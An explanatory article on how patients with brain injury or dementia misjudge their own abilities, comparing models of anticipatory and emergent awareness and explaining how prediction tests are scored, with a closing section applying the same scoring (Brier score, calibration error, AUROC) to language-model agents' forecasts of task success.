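# Predicting one's own performance: anticipatory and emergent awareness of deficits in patients and language models

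## Why clinicians ask patients to predict their own performance

In a prediction test, a person says how well they will do on a task and then attempts it, and an examiner compares the prediction with the result. Clinicians give these tests to patients with brain damage or dementia, many of whom misjudge what they can still do. More recently, researchers have asked language models to estimate their chance of succeeding at a task.

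In an early case, *Impact of memory disorder on everyday life* (Schacter, Glisky and McGlynn, 1990) describes a man with severe amnesia after an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery, had burst in his brain. For about a year and a half he denied that his memory was badly damaged. When asked directly, he would admit to a "slight" problem, but he insisted that he could return to his management job with the help of some note-taking. The investigators gave him lists of words and actions to remember and asked him to predict how many he would recall. He predicted more than he then recalled. They repeatedly went over the gap with him, hoping to teach him about his memory as well as measure what he believed about it. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) reports that on questionnaires about everyday memory he overrated himself but rated his wife quite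 accurately, so poor judgement in general does not explain his error.

### Anosognosia and the patients who have it

The man had anosognosia, which means unawareness of a deficit caused by brain damage or disease. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 for patients who seemed not to know that half their body was paralysed. Brain injury researchers more often use the term "impaired self-awareness", which also covers patients who admit to a problem but understate it.

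McGlynn and Schacter use the word anosognosia only for people who are unable to become aware of a deficit. They exclude defensive denial, in which a person knows about the deficit in some sense but will not face it. They also exclude indifference, since a patient can know that an arm is paralysed and not seem to mind.

Anosognosia is hard to distinguish from denial. In *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment*, Prigatano (2024) reviews 45 years of work with such patients and describes a 37-year-old woman with dense amnesia who smiled and said that her only difficulty was walking. When he pressed her about her memory, she became anxious and angry and insisted that it was fine. He took this for something more than unawareness and later called it denial of disability. He and a colleague proposed behavioural signs for telling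 the two apart, which one study supported and a more recent one could neither confirm nor refute. The distinction is hard to study partly because people who get upset when they talk about their disabilities often decline to join a study of denial. A prediction test does not distinguish the two either, because both could lead a patient to predict too high a score.

*Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness* (Schacter, 1990) argues that simply forgetting that they forget cannot fully explain why some amnesic patients are unaware of their deficit. Severely amnesic patients whose damage is confined to the medial temporal lobes, a region essential for forming new memories, generally know that their memory is bad. Amnesic patients who also show signs of frontal-lobe damage are generally less aware of it. People with transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary loss of memory, notice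 the problem at once, before repeated failures could have taught them about it. One man whose amnesia began in the bath asked whether he was going mad. The frontal pattern has exceptions, such as K.C., a patient Schacter describes who is substantially aware of his memory disorder despite massive damage to his left frontal lobe.

Researchers have put prediction questions to three groups of patients in particular, and the man with the aneurysm belongs to none of them.

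Traumatic brain injury often damages the frontal lobes. Patients with this kind of injury in Prigatano's rehabilitation programme could perceive changes in their senses and movement but played down, or did not report, changes in their thinking and behaviour. One young man with large bruises on both frontal lobes scored very well on many psychological tests and kept asking why he was in the programme. Prigatano watched him keep talking to a physical therapist after she had turned her head away to end the conversation. The young man was puzzled when she eventually lost patience, and when Prigatano raised it afterwards, he replied that psychologists look for problems everywhere.

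Although the deficit in Alzheimer's disease grows slowly, a patient's opinion of it can change within minutes. Schacter played two rounds of golf with a man in the early stages of the disease. Between holes, he asked the man where he had just hit his putts. The man could not remember and, shocked, said that his memory must be "a complete mess". Several minutes later, when he had forgotten this exchange, he told Schacter that he had only a slight problem, nothing to worry about.

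Not all such patients overpredict their scores the way the man with the aneurysm did. In *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer’s disease*, Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people with the disease tend to overestimate their performance when they predict it but judge it accurately soon after a test. Another review, *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, reports that their predictions are fairly accurate and that the problem lies in what they retain afterwards.

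The third group has hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, after a stroke in the opposite half of the brain. Unawareness of it usually concerns the left side. In the classic description that McGlynn and Schacter reprint, a patient asked to lift both arms lifts the healthy one and maintains that both went up. Some of these patients are otherwise lucid. One woman described her stroke correctly, including the fall and her failure to get up, and remarked that it was curious, as if she had been paralysed. Another, aged 76, knew that her memory was poor and that her left arm did not move, but denied that anything was wrong with her left leg. Because patients like her can be aware of one deficit but not another, an examiner has to ask about each ability separately.

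### Knowledge and monitoring

Psychologists file all this under metacognition, a person's knowledge of their own mental abilities together with their oversight of those abilities in use. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, take over a distinction from the psychologist John Flavell. Metacognitive knowledge is the stable part, the things a person could say about themselves on any day of the week, such as "I am bad with names". Metacognitive monitoring is the running check on how the present task is going. (Clinical models divide awareness more finely, by whether patients know of a deficit in general, notice a failure as it happens or foresee it.)

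The golfer's case shows that monitoring can work without updating knowledge. He monitored himself well enough to notice his failure and be shocked by it, but his knowledge, which Schacter's later question tested, was the same as before.

To predict their own performance, people have to judge the particular task as well as draw on what they know about their own memory. Ten words read out slowly, for example, are easier to remember than twenty read out fast. These judgements also guide behaviour. Brandt and colleagues describe monitoring and control as a loop, in which people use what they notice about their memory to decide what to do about it. Someone who doesn't expect to forget a tablet has no reason to leave the box by the kettle as a reminder.

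### What a prediction adds to a rating

Asking patients how well they know their limits can be misleading, because those who rate their awareness highest may be the least reliable. Prigatano asked patients with brain injury to rate, from 0 to 10, how aware they were of the injury's effects on them. Those whose treatment had succeeded said they were not totally aware, and staff who had worked with them for months independently agreed. Those whose treatment had failed insisted they were totally aware, but the staff saw severe and persistent problems.

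General questions about memory work little better. McGlynn and Schacter review studies from the 1980s in which patients with head injuries rated their memories no differently from healthy controls but did significantly worse on memory tests. In another study, which included 34 people with severe head injuries, self-ratings were unrelated to test scores, but the more anxious or depressed patients reported more trouble remembering. Such ratings may reflect mood as much as memory.

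An honest answer to a general question can also look like unawareness. McGlynn and Schacter give the example of hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. A patient who has learned to turn his head may truthfully say that he sees as well to the left as to the right, and a doctor may then record him as unaware of his blindness.

Clinicians can subtract a relative's rating of the patient from the patient's own rating, or the reverse. Barcenas, Klonoff and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Awareness in Survivors of an Acquired Brain Injury*, call this the most widely used approach. Sigala and colleagues object that the difference reflects not only real unawareness but also both raters' biases and differences in how they understand the questions.

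A prediction test avoids much of this by asking for a specific claim and measuring the result. Suppose a patient says she will recall eight words from a list and a few minutes later recalls four. Both figures are word counts, so the examiner can see that she was wrong by four without relying on anyone's opinion. She cannot have been thinking of her memory before the accident, or of how she copes at home with a diary, because the question was about this list. She also makes her prediction before the test, so she cannot adjust it to fit the result.

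The test does not establish how large a prediction error must be to count as abnormal. Few people have had occasion to learn how many words they can remember, and healthy adults misjudge it too, so an error means little without a comparison group. For this reason, Anderson and Schmitter-Edgecombe (2009), in *Predictions of Episodic Memory following Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, asked 29 hospital inpatients with brain injuries and 29 controls matched for age, gender and education to predict how much they would remember. The test is also narrow, because a patient might correctly predict their score on a word list and still badly misjudge how they would manage a working day.

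### How common anosognosia is and what it costs

The most recent figures come from a 2026 review by Sigala and colleagues, which reports that impaired self-awareness affects 30 to 50 percent of patients with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. Soon after the acute phase, typically within the first year, 76 to 97 percent show at least some impairment of self-awareness. The two ranges are compatible because the second includes mild cases and covers an earlier period, and awareness tends to improve with time. The review's abstract applies the lower range to all acquired brain injury, including strokes, tumours and oxygen loss, but the underlying studies are of traumatic injury, and Sigala and colleagues advise caution about extending the findings to other injuries. Barcenas and colleagues quote a range of 30 to 97 percent and say that the frequency is not well established because studies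 differ in how they measure awareness and in which patients.

Estimates for the other two groups depend just as much on method. Brandt and colleagues summarise a study of Alzheimer's disease in which between half and two-thirds of patients overestimated their memory, compared with a relative's ratings or their own test scores, by a margin that was extremely rare among healthy older people. Those patients judged their performance after the test, so the figure is not a rate of wrong predictions. For hemiplegia, McGlynn and Schacter cite a study of patients with damage to the right half of the brain, in which 12 of the 36 patients with severe motor impairment had medium or severe anosognosia for it.

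In rehabilitation, according to Sigala and colleagues, patients with poor insight engage less with treatment, rely less on workarounds such as notes and alarms, set worse goals, and end up less independent and less likely to do well at work. Some go back to driving or manage their own money when it is no longer safe. Similarly, patients in Prigatano's programme who came to a realistic view of their limitations were often willing to compensate for them and did well, while those with fixed and unrealistic views did badly. These findings don't prove that unawareness causes the bad outcomes, because more severe injuries go with less awareness and would make recovery harder in any case.

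Poor self-awareness also affects families. Barcenas and colleagues studied 59 patients leaving a rehabilitation programme, each paired with someone close to them, and found that poorer self-awareness was associated with a heavier burden on that person. The effect was modest. Awareness and time since injury together explained 13 percent of the variation in burden, and only awareness contributed significantly. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the same person supplied the burden score and half of the awareness score, and a pessimistic carer would make both the burden and the patient's awareness look worse.

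In most of the studies that Sigala and colleagues cover, patients who were more aware of their deficits were also more anxious and depressed. A clinician who tries to correct a patient's predictions therefore has to consider the possible effect on the patient's mood.

### Asking language models

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text, and that developers have trained further to follow instructions in ordinary words. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a formatted request that other software carries out before returning the result. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often hide this reasoning from the user. Before handing an agent several hours of work, a person has to decide whether to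 delegate it and how much checking to plan for. If the model forecasts a 30 percent chance of success and such forecasts are usually accurate, the person can do the job themselves or break it into smaller pieces. If the forecast is 90 percent but the true chance is 30, they will probably lose the time, and they may also accept a wrong result because they saw no reason to check it.

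## Three levels of awareness and the models that revised them

Clinicians still describe awareness after brain injury with a scheme that Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989) proposed in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*. They divided deficits of awareness into three types and argued that the type determines which compensations a patient can use. Compensations are workarounds for a deficit, such as a diary, an alarm or a daughter's call when a pill is due.

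Intellectual awareness is general knowledge that one has a deficit, independent of any particular task, and includes some grasp of what the deficit means for daily life. Emergent awareness is noticing a difficulty or error as it happens. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing, before a task, that a deficit will make it difficult. Later writers call this scheme a pyramid. Sigala and colleagues describe intellectual awareness as the base, emergent awareness as requiring intellectual awareness, and anticipatory awareness, at the top, as requiring both.

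The scheme was meant to guide treatment. Bergquist and Malec (2002) report that Crosson's group expected treatment to fail unless the therapist first identified the patient's level of awareness, because that level determines how far patients apply what they learn to other settings. For example, a patient may use his diary well while a therapist is in the room but leave it in a drawer at home.

### One shopping trip at each level

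Suppose a woman has had a poor memory since a car crash and does her family's food shopping every Saturday. If she has no awareness of the deficit, she says her memory is fine, goes without a list and comes home with half of what she went for. She may tell her husband that the shop had run out of eggs. Someone else has to arrange any help she gets, so her husband puts a list in her coat pocket or has the groceries delivered. Crosson and colleagues call this external compensation. She only has to go along with it, but she may well throw the list away because she thinks her memory is fine.

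With intellectual awareness alone, she can tell a therapist that she has been forgetful since the crash and that it shows when she shops. But on the Saturday itself, she doesn't stop at the front door to think that today's trip will be hard, and in the shop she walks past the eggs without sensing that anything is missing. She can still learn a fixed rule, to take a list whenever she goes shopping. This is situational compensation, because the kind of situation triggers it, and she doesn't have to judge whether a particular trip calls for a list. However, she will write a list even for a single pint of milk, and the rule won't help her in other situations.

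If she has emergent awareness as well, she notices the failure as it happens. Halfway round the shop she realises that she can't remember what else she came for, so she phones home or walks back along the aisles to jog her memory. This is called recognition compensation because she starts the workaround when she recognises the problem herself. But by then she is already in the shop, so if nobody answers the phone, she has no list to fall back on.

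With anticipatory awareness, she thinks on Friday evening about Saturday's shopping. She has to buy fifteen things for a birthday meal at a supermarket she doesn't know, with two children with her. She expects to lose track, so she writes a list and sorts it by aisle. When she only needs milk from the corner shop, she expects no trouble and takes no list. This is anticipatory compensation, the most efficient of the four kinds and the only one that starts from a forecast about a particular task.

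A therapist who accepts the pyramid will match the treatment to the patient's level of awareness. Sigala and colleagues suggest that a patient who knows about the deficit but misses errors as they happen may benefit from feedback during the task, while a patient with a more general lack of awareness first needs help understanding that the deficit exists.

### What the pyramid rules out

If each kind of awareness is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and the pyramid allows four of them. A patient may have no awareness, intellectual awareness alone, intellectual and emergent awareness, or all three. Nobody should notice failures or foresee them without knowing in general that they have a deficit. Nor should anyone know of the deficit and foresee trouble but then fail to notice it when it comes. These are strong claims, and a clear case of any forbidden combination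 would count against the model. (Researchers have since tested the order, with mixed results.)

The claim that people must know they have a deficit before they can notice its effects makes it hard to see how anyone could discover a deficit from experience. People would normally learn that their memory has got worse by noticing that they keep forgetting things, but if the claim is right, someone else has to tell them first. The people with transient global amnesia described earlier seem to be an exception, since they notice the trouble at once.

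A defender of the pyramid can reply that noticing an odd event is different from recognising it as the effect of a deficit. If the shopper unpacks her bags, finds no eggs and blames the shop, she has noticed the missing eggs but not a memory failure. To attribute the missing eggs to her memory, she needs some idea that her memory fails.

This reply can make the pyramid true by definition. CHSS eLearning's *Insight and awareness*, a teaching page on stroke care, defines emergent awareness as knowing that one has a problem and being able to recognise it when it is happening. On that definition, no study could find a patient who had emergent awareness without intellectual awareness. To test whether noticing a problem depends on knowing about it, researchers have to measure the two separately.

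Knowledge of a deficit also comes in degrees. Schacter's golfing partner noticed his memory failing but soon afterwards admitted to only a slight problem. Whether he is a counterexample depends on whether admitting to a slight problem counts as intellectual awareness, and the three labels don't specify that.

The top of the pyramid is also open to doubt, because anticipatory awareness may not need emergent awareness beneath it. The shopper might know that she forgets things because her husband has told her. She could work out that fifteen items will be too many to remember and write a list, yet fail to notice in the shop that she has skipped a line. She would then have foreseen a difficulty by reasoning from what she knew, without being able to catch errors as they happened.

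### Toglia and Kirk's model

Toglia and Kirk (2000), in *Understanding awareness deficits following brain injury*, built on Crosson's concepts but dropped their fixed order. Their Dynamic Comprehensive Model of Awareness separates what people know and believe about themselves before a task from the awareness that the task activates, much as psychologists separate metacognitive knowledge from monitoring.

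Macey Cho summarizes the stored part of the model as having two aspects. One is knowledge about how thinking works, what different tasks demand and which strategies help. The other is a person's understanding of their own abilities and limits. The shopper needs both, because she might know that her memory is poor and still not know that a long list is harder to remember than a short one, or that grouping the items would help.

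Toglia and Kirk call the active part online awareness, where "online" means in the course of dealing with a task and has nothing to do with the internet. It begins before the task, when the shopper considers what the trip will demand and forms an expectation of how it will go. Her stored beliefs and her mood both affect that expectation. As she shops, she keeps track of how she is doing and compares it with what she expected. If it is going worse than she expected, she may slow down, go back an aisle or change her method. Afterwards she judges how it went. One bad Saturday will probably not change her view of her memory, but many of them might, because in this model repeated gaps between expectation and result gradually revise the stored knowledge. (The Cognitive Awareness Model, a separate account, deals with how that revision can fail.)

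What people know therefore shapes what they expect and notice, and their knowledge changes with what they notice. This avoids the pyramid's difficulty with learning, because a person can notice failures first and draw the general conclusion later.

Toglia and Kirk rejected a fixed order for several reasons. Their model treats knowledge and online awareness as distinct, so either can fail without the other. Toglia later illustrated this with a person who acknowledges difficulties with daily activities in an interview but can't use that knowledge while doing them, and she added that the reverse also happens. The first case is consistent with the pyramid, as intellectual awareness without emergent awareness, but the reverse is not.

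Awareness also varies with the task. Toglia and Kirk wrote that anticipatory or emergent awareness "may be evident on some tasks and situations but not on others". It depends on how familiar and difficult the task is, and on the person's motivation and emotional state. If the shopper foresees every problem with the supermarket trip but none with the household accounts, no single level describes her. A therapist who placed her at the top of the pyramid because of her excellent shopping list could badly misjudge whether she should handle money.

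For treatment, Toglia and Kirk recommended familiar tasks because they give patients something to compare their present performance with. A woman who remembers doing the weekly shop in half an hour without a list can see that it now takes her twice as long. She has no such standard for a computerised attention test she has never taken. They also thought patients learn more when they discover their own errors than when a therapist points them out.

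Sigala and colleagues also predict from the model that intellectual awareness should depend mainly on memory, while emergent and anticipatory awareness should depend on executive functions, the abilities people use to control and check their own thinking. Severe impairment should therefore damage all three kinds of awareness, but moderate impairment may damage only the emergent and anticipatory kinds. This pattern is also consistent with the pyramid model, in which patients can lose the upper levels and keep the base. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need patients who have lost intellectual awareness but kept the other two kinds.

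Toglia and Kirk's model fits more patients than the pyramid does, partly because it rules out so little. If any component can be impaired while any other is intact, depending on the task and the person's mood, almost any result is compatible with the model. Its clearer predictions are that online awareness varies more between tasks than stored knowledge does and changes sooner with treatment.

### Two decades of research on the model

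In *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness*, Toglia and Goverover (2022) reviewed how researchers had used the model since 2000. From several hundred articles that cited it, they kept 54 that made real use of its concepts. Of these, 27 dealt with the relation between general and online awareness, 22 with treatment, and 5 with other influences on awareness. About two-thirds of the studies involved people with brain injuries, while others applied the model to dementia, multiple sclerosis, HIV, bipolar disorder and schoolchildren's handwriting. Since Toglia co-created the model and the search left out studies that never cited it, the review is better evidence of the model's influence than of its accuracy.

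Thirteen studies measured both general and online awareness, and the two were related in some studies but not in others. Toglia and Goverover conclude that the two kinds of awareness dissociate in many groups of people, but they note that only two studies measured both in relation to the same activity. Others compared, for example, patients' answers about daily living with their ability to spot errors on an abstract laboratory task. Even if a patient's knowledge and monitoring were closely linked, she could do well on one measure and badly on the other because she judges her cooking more accurately than her performance on an unfamiliar test.

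Some direct evidence supports the idea that awareness depends on the task. In a 2014 study summarised in the review, Rotenberg-Shpigelman, Rosen-Shilo and Maeir found that people with brain injuries had worse anticipatory and emergent awareness in complex everyday activities, such as shopping and cooking, than in basic ones, such as washing and dressing.

There is much less evidence for the dynamic part of the model. To show that knowledge and online awareness change each other, researchers have to follow the same people over time, and only two of the 27 studies on the relation between them did so. The treatment studies come closer. Toglia and Goverover count 13 that support an improvement in online awareness and 8 that support an improvement in general awareness, where more of the studies gave only partial support. The model predicts this pattern. But some of the treatment studies never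 measured online awareness, many treated only a handful of patients, and the treatments and measures differed so much that Toglia and Goverover advise against firm conclusions.

### Where anticipatory awareness belongs

Toglia and Kirk's division, unlike the pyramid, raises the question of whether patients who predict how they will do on a task are reporting stored knowledge or already monitoring.

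Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, use "online" only for awareness during a task and "offline" for reflection before or after it. They therefore class prediction, or anticipatory awareness, as offline and compare it to Toglia and Kirk's metacognitive knowledge. They also draw on an older hierarchy by the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss. Its lowest level is recognising a deficit, the middle level is adapting one's behaviour to it, and the highest is placing it in time, so that one can imagine the problems it will cause later. They assign estimating one's performance before a task to the highest level.

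Sigala and colleagues instead classify anticipatory awareness as part of online monitoring. In their reading of Toglia and Kirk, online monitoring has two components: recognising errors as they occur (emergent awareness) and appraising the demands of the current task (anticipatory awareness). O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2007) had already grouped the two this way in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, which compared 31 patients with 31 healthy people.

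Part of this disagreement is about what "online" means. Terneusen and colleagues consider a task to start when the person begins to perform it, so a prediction comes too early to be online. Toglia and Kirk also count the moments just before and just after, when the person has the task in front of them and is thinking about it. Sigala and colleagues represent Toglia and Kirk's view more accurately, since appraising the task is one step of online awareness in the original model.

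The timing of the question matters for the same reason. The Self-Regulation Skills Interview has six questions about a difficulty the patient has already identified, some of them about how well the patient anticipates it. Some researchers have used it to measure online awareness. Toglia and Goverover object that it measures general awareness, because patients answer it away from any activity, and a person can give the right answers in an interview and then fail to act on them. By this standard, asking patients whether they would have trouble with a shopping trip tests stored knowledge. A test of online awareness would give them the shopping list and ask how many of the items they will forget.

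The rest of the disagreement is about what people draw on to predict their performance, which is probably both stored knowledge and online awareness. Toglia and Goverover concede that people use stored knowledge and beliefs to judge how difficult a task will be, although most of the studies they reviewed treat the accuracy of predictions as a measure of online awareness. The clinical article *Changes in Self-Awareness Following Traumatic Brain Injury* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes an informal test in which patients predict how much of a task they can do without help, and recommends discussing the result to gauge intellectual awareness.

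### What this means for a prediction score

Suppose the shopper predicts that she will remember nine items from a list of twelve, but she remembers four. If her prediction came from stored knowledge, she overestimates her memory. She should then overpredict on other memory tasks too, and a therapist would work on her general understanding of the injury. If she misjudged the task instead, she may know that her memory is poor but not have considered how long the list was or that she couldn't take notes. She might then judge a familiar task quite accurately, and she needs practice in assessing tasks before she starts them.

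The score is the same in both cases, so the examiner needs more information. Asking her separately about her memory in general would show whether she knows of the deficit. Varying the difficulty of the list would also help. If her predictions fall as the lists get harder but always stay too high, she is judging the difficulty reasonably well but starting from an inflated view of herself. If she says her memory is bad but predicts the same share of every list, she is probably not taking the task into account. Accurate predictions need the same care, because a patient who always recalls about four items may have learned to say "four" without considering the list.

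The classification also affects how to interpret an improvement in a patient's predictions. In Toglia and Kirk's model, online awareness can shift quickly, while stored knowledge changes slowly. A patient whose predictions become accurate during treatment may have learned how hard the therapist's tasks are but still believe she is ready to return to her old job.

How researchers classify predictions can change what a study appears to show. In a 2017 study of older adults with HIV that Toglia and Goverover discuss, Fazeli and colleagues found that general awareness was more closely associated with task performance than online awareness was. But they had counted the accuracy of predictions as part of general awareness. Had they counted it as online awareness, as most researchers do, online awareness might have had the closer association. Classification also makes the pyramid hard to test, because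 a researcher who treats predictions as a measure of general knowledge can't also use them to find out whether foresight depends on that knowledge.

Terneusen and colleagues link anticipatory awareness, the highest level, to the right frontal lobe. Their evidence comes largely from questionnaires that compare patients' ratings of themselves with ratings by relatives or carers. They count these as measures of anticipatory awareness because patients have to estimate how well they will manage daily activities in the near future, but Toglia and Goverover report that most researchers use the same kind of comparison to measure general awareness. None of the eight imaging studies that Terneusen and colleagues reviewed asked patients to predict their performance before a task, so the link to the right frontal lobe may not hold for measures based on such predictions.

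An accurate prediction may fall short of what some clinicians mean by anticipatory awareness. Bergquist and Malec take Crosson's highest level to include using knowledge of one's strengths and weaknesses to choose activities and make plans, and CHSS eLearning also includes deliberate plans to compensate. A patient who correctly predicts that she will forget eight of the twelve items, but then goes to the shop without a list, would not meet that standard. An examiner has to watch what a patient does after making the prediction to tell whether she meets it.

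## How a prediction test is run and scored

An examiner can run a prediction test with a list of twenty words and a sheet of paper. She tells the patient that she will read the words aloud and that he will then say back as many as he can in any order. Before reading them, she asks how many he expects to recall. Some researchers ask about an imagined task instead. In *Relationships between episodic memory performance prediction and sociodemographic variables*, interviewers asked 359 older people in São Paulo how many of ten pictures they would remember after looking at them for 30 seconds, and only later tested them on ten pictures.

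A patient who has already practised the task can base his prediction on how the practice went. Fernandez-Duque and Black (2007), in *Metacognitive judgment and denial of deficit*, tried to limit this. Their participants had to name the ink colour of a word, which is hard when the word "red" is in green ink. Before predicting their performance, the participants saw one example of each kind of trial, but the experimenter gave the answers, so they had little experience of their own to go on.

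Once the patient has heard the list, the examiner may ask for a second prediction before he recalls anything. By now he may have noticed that he has forgotten the early words, and he might lower his prediction from 12 to 8. He then recalls what he can. Before telling him his score, the examiner asks for a post-task estimate of how many words he thinks he got right. She can then repeat the procedure with a new list, on the same day or weeks later.

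Researchers generally use the prediction to measure anticipatory awareness and the post-task estimate to measure how well the patient monitored himself. *Measuring Adolescent Self-Awareness and Accuracy Using a Performance-Based Assessment and Parental Report* links this estimate to the ability to recognise and correct errors during a task, which is close to emergent awareness. The link is indirect, because a patient can count up the words he remembers saying without having noticed at the time that he was stuck. To measure emergent awareness directly, the examiner has to question him during the task or record whether he corrects himself. His prediction for a later list shows whether he is updating his expectations. The examiner has to ask a separate question to assess intellectual awareness.

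Researchers can follow the same order with an agent. They describe a task and ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, ask again partway through, and ask once more after it has finished but before they check its work. Since each task usually ends in either success or failure, they need many tasks to judge whether the agent's estimates are accurate.

### One prediction for the test or one for each item

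A prediction of "twelve out of twenty" is global, a single figure for the whole test, but the examiner can also ask about each word separately. The Alzheimer's studies that Brandt and colleagues reviewed used both methods, and the item-by-item judgements took several forms. In a judgement of learning, a person studies an item, such as a pair of words, and immediately predicts whether they will remember it. In a feeling-of-knowing judgement, they predict whether they will recognise an answer, often one they have just failed to recall. In one version, the examiner read out the names and backgrounds of five people, asked the participant to predict their memory for each, and then had them pick the right answer from eight. In a judgement of confidence, the person answers first and then says how sure they are.

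A global prediction shows whether a patient overestimates his memory overall, but not whether he knows which words he will forget. A patient who predicts five words and recalls five may have had no idea which five they would be. Item-by-item judgements can show whether he knows, and can also reveal a patient who is too hopeful about every word but still gives higher ratings to the words he will remember. However, they make the test longer, and stopping to judge each word may change how well he learns it.

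### Scoring a prediction against a count

The simplest score is the signed error:

signed error = predicted score − actual score

The signed error is the predicted score minus the actual score, so a positive value means that the person predicted too high. The absolute error is the same difference without its sign. Suppose a patient predicts that he will recall 12 of 20 words, recalls 5, and then estimates that he recalled 6. His prediction has a signed error of +7, and his post-task estimate has a signed error of +1. He greatly overestimated his recall before the task but judged it fairly accurately afterwards.

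For a group of people or a set of tasks, researchers average the predictions and the results:

overconfidence = mean predicted performance − mean actual performance

The mean signed error is the average of predicted scores minus actual scores, so a negative result means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a group can look accurate even when none of its members predicted accurately. If one patient predicts six words too many and another six too few, their mean signed error is zero but their mean absolute error is six.

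The subtraction makes sense only if the prediction and the result are in the same units, as they are for word counts. For other tests, researchers have to build a common scale. In *Metacognitive knowledge and experience across multiple cognitive domains in euthymic bipolar disorder*, participants rated how they expected to do compared with healthy people their age, from −3 (profoundly below average) to +3 (superior). The researchers chose these numbers to match z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average. The comparison works only if a participant who says "well below average" means roughly two standard deviations below it.

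Bourke, Trender and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing prospective and retrospective metacognitive accuracy following traumatic brain injury*, had participants complete eight smartphone tasks and rate after each one, from 0 to 100, how well they had done compared with other people. The researchers converted the test scores to the same range. Reaction times have no natural maximum, so for those tasks they used the best and worst results in their sample as the ends of the scale. A few very slow people could then push an average performer's converted score up to 80. If that performer sensibly rated himself at 50, he would appear underconfident by 30 points. An error of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person judged himself correctly, and comparisons between groups are more informative than any one person's score.

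### When a low score produces the gap

Suppose a healthy person also predicts 12 words but recalls 11. Her signed error is +1, while the patient's is +7. The difference comes entirely from how many words each recalled, since their predictions were the same.

Fernandez-Duque and Black describe this problem as regression toward the mean. People's judgements never follow their performance perfectly, so the worst performers tend to overestimate themselves and the best to underestimate themselves. In the extreme case, everybody predicts the same score, say 12. Someone who recalls 5 has then overestimated by 7, and someone who recalls 16 has underestimated by 4, although neither knows more about their own memory than the other. Real predictions can come close to this. Among the older people in São Paulo, the correlation between predicted and actual recall was only 0.11, where 0 means no relation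 and 1 a perfect one.

The brain injury study by Bourke and colleagues illustrates the same difficulty. Its 111 patients scored lower than its 84 controls on six of the eight tasks but rated themselves significantly lower on only one, a test of working memory. On average, the patients rated themselves 2.65 points above their scores, and the controls rated themselves 8.41 points below theirs. The patients therefore overestimated themselves relative to the controls, even though their average error was closer to zero.

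A change in performance can also shift the error toward underconfidence. In *Hemisphere‐specific effects of prefrontal theta‐burst stimulation on visual recognition memory accuracy*, researchers stimulated participants' brains with magnetic pulses before a 24-question memory test. The stimulation did not significantly change how many answers participants predicted they would get right. But their predictions were more underconfident after stimulation of the right prefrontal area than after a sham treatment, because their scores had risen.

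A large prediction error alone doesn't show that an injury has damaged the patient's judgement, but it still matters in practice. A patient who expects to remember 12 things and remembers 5 may leave his shopping list at home, whatever the reason for his mistake. Clinicians could also argue that failing to lower a prediction after memory loss is exactly what they mean by unawareness.

An examiner can find out by comparing him with healthy people whose recall has been lowered to his level by a longer delay or less time to study. If they also predict seven words too many, his error is ordinary for someone with his score. The examiner can also test abilities that the disease has largely spared. Fernandez-Duque and Black did this with ten patients who had a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behaviour and personality. These patients overestimated themselves on tests of attention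 and perception, compared with healthy people and people with early Alzheimer's disease, which makes poor performance a less likely explanation.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Forecasts that give a language model's chance of success on each task require different scores, because a single forecast of 70 percent is neither right nor wrong. Suppose a model attempts five tasks, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

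| Task | Predicted chance of success | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The mean prediction is 0.80 and the model succeeds on 0.40 of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared error:

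Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of tasks, p is the predicted chance for a task and y is its outcome. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.84, so the model's Brier score is 1.84 ÷ 5 = 0.368. This is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by answering 0.5 every time. Squaring gives confident mistakes more weight, and task B alone accounts for almost half of the total.

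Expected calibration error measures calibration on its own. Researchers sort the tasks into groups, usually called bins, with similar predictions. In each bin they take the gap between the mean prediction and the share of tasks that succeeded, ignoring its sign. They then average these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks:

expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |mean prediction in the bin − success rate in the bin|

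Here n is the number of tasks in the bin. If each distinct prediction has its own bin, the gaps are 0.4 for the tasks at 0.9, 0.2 for the task at 0.8, and 0.7 for the tasks at 0.7. Their weighted average, the score, is 0.48. If all five tasks go into one bin, the score is 0.40. The choice of bins therefore affects the score, and a bin with one or two tasks gives a very unreliable success rate.

AUROC measures discrimination. To calculate it, researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher prediction, with a tie counting as half:

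AUROC = (pairs in which the success had the higher prediction + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The model has two successes and three failures, which make six pairs of one success and one failure. The prediction for task A ties with B's and is higher than D's and E's, for 2.5 points. The prediction for task C is lower than B's and higher than D's and E's, for 2 points. The AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75.

If the model had given the same prediction for every task, whatever it was, all six pairs would be ties and its AUROC would be 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, the same as guessing. If that prediction had been 0.4, its overconfidence and expected calibration error would both be zero, and its Brier score would fall to 0.24. All three scores would be better than before, but the predictions would be useless to someone deciding which of the five tasks to hand over.

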